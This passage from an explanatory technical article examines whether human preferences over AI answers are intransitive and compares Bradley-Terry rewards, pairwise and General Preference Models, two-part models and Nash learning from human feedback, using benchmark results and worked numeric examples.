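The order can also change if two answers are nearly tied. When a rater prefers A to B and each pair among three answers is compared equally often, a scalar reward still ranks B above A if B's win rate against C exceeds A's by more than twice A's lead over 50% against B. The similarity effect on Arena is large enough to cause such a reversal. In the earlier example, A beat its older version A′ 66.5% of the time, A′ beat an unrelated model B 51.2% of the time, and A beat B 63.4% of the time. If these were the only three models, A′ would win 42.4% of its comparisons and B would win 42.7%, so Bradley-Terry would rank B above A′. Dozens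 of other opponents dilute the effect on a real leaderboard, but it may be less diluted in a reward model's training data, since developers often compare several answers from the same chatbot.

Xing is more worried about differences that raters fail to notice. Suppose one summary contains a serious error that only 10% of raters spot, and the other 90% choose at random. The summary without the error wins 55% of the time, so a reward model scores the two almost equally. Xing proves that we can't tell from choice shares alone whether a difference is small or is large but rarely noticed. A more flexible model wouldn't help, because it would reproduce the same 55%.

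### Models that read both answers

The most direct alternative to a scalar reward is a pairwise preference model, which takes the prompt and both answers as input and outputs the probability that a person would choose the first. Since it doesn't score answers separately, it can represent any set of choice probabilities, including sets that form a cycle.

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) suggests starting with a language model that can already answer "which do you prefer?" and training it further on human choices. The paper also points out that the ideal pairwise model doesn't depend on how often each pair appears in the training data. In the uneven cycle above, it would still predict that C beats A 60% of the time. A model trained on limited data, though, could give a poor estimate for a rare pair.

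Ranking 100 answers takes 100 scores from a scalar reward model but 4,950 comparisons from a more flexible pairwise one. The pairwise model's output can also depend on which answer comes first, and Zhang and colleagues report that shuffling the order during training doesn't fully fix this. Averaging the outputs from both orders would, but it doubles the computation.

Their General Preference Model avoids both problems by computing a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each answer separately. In the smallest version, the list has two numbers, which we can picture as an arrow with a length and a direction. The log-odds of choosing A over B are

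s(A,B) = length of A × length of B × sin(angle from A to B)

Measuring the angle in the other direction reverses the sign of its sine, so s(B,A) is always −s(A,B), a property called antisymmetry. The order of presentation therefore can't matter.

Three arrows of length 0.684, pointing at 0°, 120° and 240°, reproduce the 60% cycle. Each is 120° behind the next, and 0.684 × 0.684 × sin 120° is 0.405, the log-odds of 60%. If all the arrows fall within the same half-circle, the answers have a clear order. Larger versions give each answer several arrows and add up the results. A separate part of the network uses the prompt to set how much each arrow counts.

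Two numbers per answer aren't always enough. Suppose three answers form a cycle and a fourth beats all of them, as Gemini 2.5 Pro did in Arena's vision table. The cycle's three arrows must be spread around the whole circle, but the fourth answer can beat only arrows in the half-circle ahead of it, so it can't beat all three. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that this combination requires at least four numbers per answer, and its four-number construction handles a cycle of any length. The paper also argues that any fixed number will fail for some cycles, but its proof of this fixes the cycle's arrows in advance.

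### Splitting preferences into two parts

Huang and colleagues' solution is to give each answer both a score and a set of arrows:

log-odds of A over B = [ r(A) − r(B) ] + s(A,B)

The first part is an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward, which gives each answer a score and so can only represent an order. The second is a General Preference Model, which is meant to represent whatever the scores can't. An answer with a high enough score can beat every answer in a cycle.

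The idea comes from a theorem in game theory. An answer's score is its average log-odds against all the answers, including zero for itself. The differences between these scores are the transitive part of the log-odds, and the remainder is the cyclic part. The table shows this split for the rater who picks A over B 70% of the time, B over C 60% of the time and A over C 65% of the time.

| | A over B | B over C | C over A |
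|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds of her choices | 0.85 | 0.41 | −0.62 |
| Transitive part | 0.64 | 0.19 | −0.83 |
| Cyclic part | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

Her majority choices follow the order A, B, C, so this is another example of Singh and Davidov's point that preferences can have a cyclic part without forming a cycle. So if the cyclic part of such a model improves its predictions, that doesn't show that anyone's preferences are circular.

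The trained model doesn't separate the parts cleanly either. The second part is purely cyclic only if the arrows average to zero. In one trained model, Huang and colleagues found an average of about (0.13, −0.51), and they acknowledge that the arrows may carry some of the transitive signal. We therefore can't use the size of the second part to measure how circular human preferences are.

### Do the gains come from cycles?

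Both papers trained their models on Skywork, a public collection of about 80,000 comparisons, and neither reports how many of the labels came from people. Both tested the models on RewardBench, where the task is to pick the better of two answers. Huang and colleagues also used RewardBench 2, where the task is to pick a correct answer out of four. The table shows each method's average accuracy at its best embedding size.

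| Test and base model | Bradley-Terry | General Preference Model | Two-part model |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, Gemma 2B (Zhang) | 74.9% | 82.3% | – |
| RewardBench, Llama 8B (Zhang) | 90.6% | 91.9% | – |
| RewardBench, Gemma 2B (Huang) | 79.8% | 81.0% | 82.2% |
| RewardBench, Llama 8B (Huang) | 90.5% | 91.1% | 92.0% |
| RewardBench 2, Gemma 2B (Huang) | 55.9% | 56.4% | 57.6% |
| RewardBench 2, Llama 8B (Huang) | 70.1% | 70.1% | 71.0% |

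The largest gain over a Bradley-Terry baseline is 7.4 points, for the General Preference Model on Gemma. When Huang and colleagues retrained both models, the gain fell to 1.2 points, mostly because their baseline scored five points higher. Gains of about a point are hard to interpret when the baseline can change this much between two training runs.

Cycles can't explain these gains. Two answers can't form a cycle, and when a test only requires picking the correct answer out of four, a scalar reward can get a perfect score by ranking that answer first. The extra numbers must help in some other way, perhaps by making the model easier to train.

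Huang and colleagues also highlight the part of RewardBench 2 in which several answers are equally correct. Their model scored 74.5% there with Llama, and the best alternative scored 73.5%. All the percentages for this part correspond to whole numbers of questions out of 102, so the lead is apparently a single question.

The clearest successes come from datasets constructed to contain cycles, like the UltraFeedback sets described earlier. Huang and colleagues built similar sets in which a fourth answer beats all three in the cycle, and the two-part model learned these faster than the General Preference Model did. These tests show that the models can represent cycles, but not whether people's choices contain them.

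Both teams also used their models to train chatbots. A chatbot wrote several answers to each prompt, the preference model compared them, and training made the chatbot more likely to produce the winning answers. AI judges then compared the chatbots' answers with those of a reference model on AlpacaEval. In Zhang and colleagues' main results, chatbots trained with the General Preference Model had a higher win rate than those trained with Bradley-Terry in all 12 comparisons. After an adjustment for answer length, they had a lower win rate in 10 of the 12. Their answers were longer, in one case averaging 3,249 tokens (pieces of words) compared with 1,969.

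Huang and colleagues' chatbots didn't have this problem. With the Gemma-based preference models, the length-adjusted win rate after three rounds was 40.1% for Bradley-Terry, 43.0% for the two-part model, and 44.8% for the two-part model whose parts were reweighted during training. With the Llama-based models, the figures were 40.6%, 40.6% and 41.9%, in the same order. The judge was GPT-4o mini, which agreed with one human evaluator on 442 of 500 pairs.

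In round t, the training schedule multiplies the transitive part by 1 + 1/√t and the cyclic part by 1 − 1/√t. The first round therefore ignores the cyclic part, and in the third and last round the transitive part still has 3.7 times the weight of the cyclic part. Reversing the schedule, so that training started with the cyclic part alone, lowered the Llama-based result to 38.7%. These differences are small for a benchmark with 805 prompts, but they don't suggest that the chatbot needed more of the cyclic part.

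### Nash learning from human feedback

A model that can represent cycles creates a new problem, because there may be no best answer to train toward. Munos and colleagues treat training as a game between two chatbots. Each answers the same prompt, and its payoff is the probability that a person would prefer its answer. The goal is a chatbot π that does as well as possible against its toughest opponent π′:

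choose π to maximise the minimum over π′ of P(π beats π′)

Both players face the same game, so the solution wins at least 50% of the time on average against any opponent. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

If one answer is a Condorcet winner, the solution is to give that answer every time. Otherwise, the chatbot has to vary its answers, as Liu and colleagues prove for preferences without ties. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 70% of the time and C beats A 55% of the time. Each answer's share is proportional to the winning margin between the other two, so the chatbot gives A 57% of the time, B 14% and C 29%. A rival that always gave C would beat a chatbot that always gave A, but would only tie with this mixture.

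Nash learning can differ from reward training even when choices fit Bradley-Terry perfectly. Suppose one chatbot's answers always score 0, while another's score 10 on 40% of its attempts and −3 on the rest. The second has the higher average reward, 2.2, but people would prefer its answer only about 43% of the time. The methods differ because reward training maximises the average score and Nash learning maximises the win rate, not because people's choices are intransitive.

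To approximate the equilibrium, Munos and colleagues have the chatbot compete against a blend of its current version and the starting model, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. They tested this on summaries of Reddit posts, with Google's PaLM 2 as the judge. The best version beat each of the 13 other models, winning 59.8% of the time against one trained with an ordinary reward. But those two used different models of preference, and Munos and colleagues say the experiment was not meant to show that their method is superior. The win rates also reflect the preferences of an AI judge rather than those of people.

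### Whose preferences are intransitive?

Supporters of these methods usually justify them by saying that human preferences are intransitive. Zhang et al. and Huang et al. both cite Tversky's 1969 experiments on selected students. Huang et al. also cite work on Condorcet's paradox, which is about groups. They compare human preferences to the board game Stratego, in which the marshal beats the miner, the miner beats the mine and the mine beats the marshal. They hypothesize that preferences over AI answers work the same way.

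Zhang and colleagues offer two examples of cycles that they say occur without any change of criteria. In one, which compares three descriptions of an arts centre in Mississippi, they say that A beats B because it is more accurate, that "some evaluators" prefer B to C, and that others prefer C to A. If different people hold these preferences, the example shows disagreement between people rather than a cycle in one person's preferences. The criteria also seem to change, from accuracy to discussing the right institution to thoroughness.

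Munos and colleagues describe individual intransitivity as a long-standing research question and point out that pooled preferences can be circular even if every person is transitive. Their preference model explicitly describes a crowd, giving the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers one answer to another. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) defines its preference model the same way, with a randomly chosen annotator. Liu and colleagues' argument for Nash learning likewise starts from people who each have a strict ranking.

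Disagreement is a good reason to doubt that one score per answer can describe a whole population, but a pairwise model of the average person isn't the only remedy. Suppose 60% of users are beginners who rank three explanations A, B, C, and 40% are experts who rank them B, C, A. The pooled choices are 60% for A over B, 100% for B over C and 60% for A over C. The methods lead to different chatbots:

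| Method | Answer for beginners | Answer for experts |
|---|---|---|
| One scalar reward, equal counts | B, their second choice | B, their first choice |
| Pairwise model with Nash learning | A, their first choice | A, their last choice |
| Separate scalar reward for each group | A, their first choice | B, their first choice |

The single reward picks B because it has the highest average win rate, 70%. Nash learning picks A because a majority prefers it to each alternative. If the chatbot must give everyone the same answer, which choice is fairer depends on one's values. If it can find out who is asking, a separate reward for each group is better for both, and each is an ordinary transitive reward.

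### Hidden context

In this example, the user's expertise is hidden context, something that affects people's choices but is missing from the training data. Other examples are a rater's instructions, the criterion she had in mind and how tired she was. A reward model trained without this information has to average over it. If developers record expertise and add it to the prompt, a single scalar reward can fit both groups.

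Hidden context can also vary within one person. If a rater's priorities shift from day to day, her comparisons may violate weak stochastic transitivity (WST) when pooled across days, even though a scalar reward could describe them on any one day. A general preference model would reproduce the resulting cycle, and Nash learning would then vary its answers at random. Asking the rater what she wants that day would serve her better than random variation.

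When nobody has recorded the context, researchers can try to infer it. Some methods assume that there are several types of annotator, then estimate each type's reward and which type each annotator belongs to. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a proof that pairwise choices alone can't identify these types, and that rankings of three or more responses are necessary. If 60% of the pooled choices favor A over B, we still can't tell whether the people who chose A would also choose it over C.

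For now, cycles in one person's comparisons of AI answers are a weak reason to give up scalar rewards, because hardly anyone has measured them. Researchers could do so by having the same rater compare all three pairs among three answers. The rater's choices would form either a cycle or a ranking, and repeating the comparisons would show how often that person's preferences really are circular. On Arena, which pools votes from many people, a general preference model barely improved predictions. Disagreement between people is much better documented. A developer who knows who made each choice can start by fitting separate rewards to individuals or groups.
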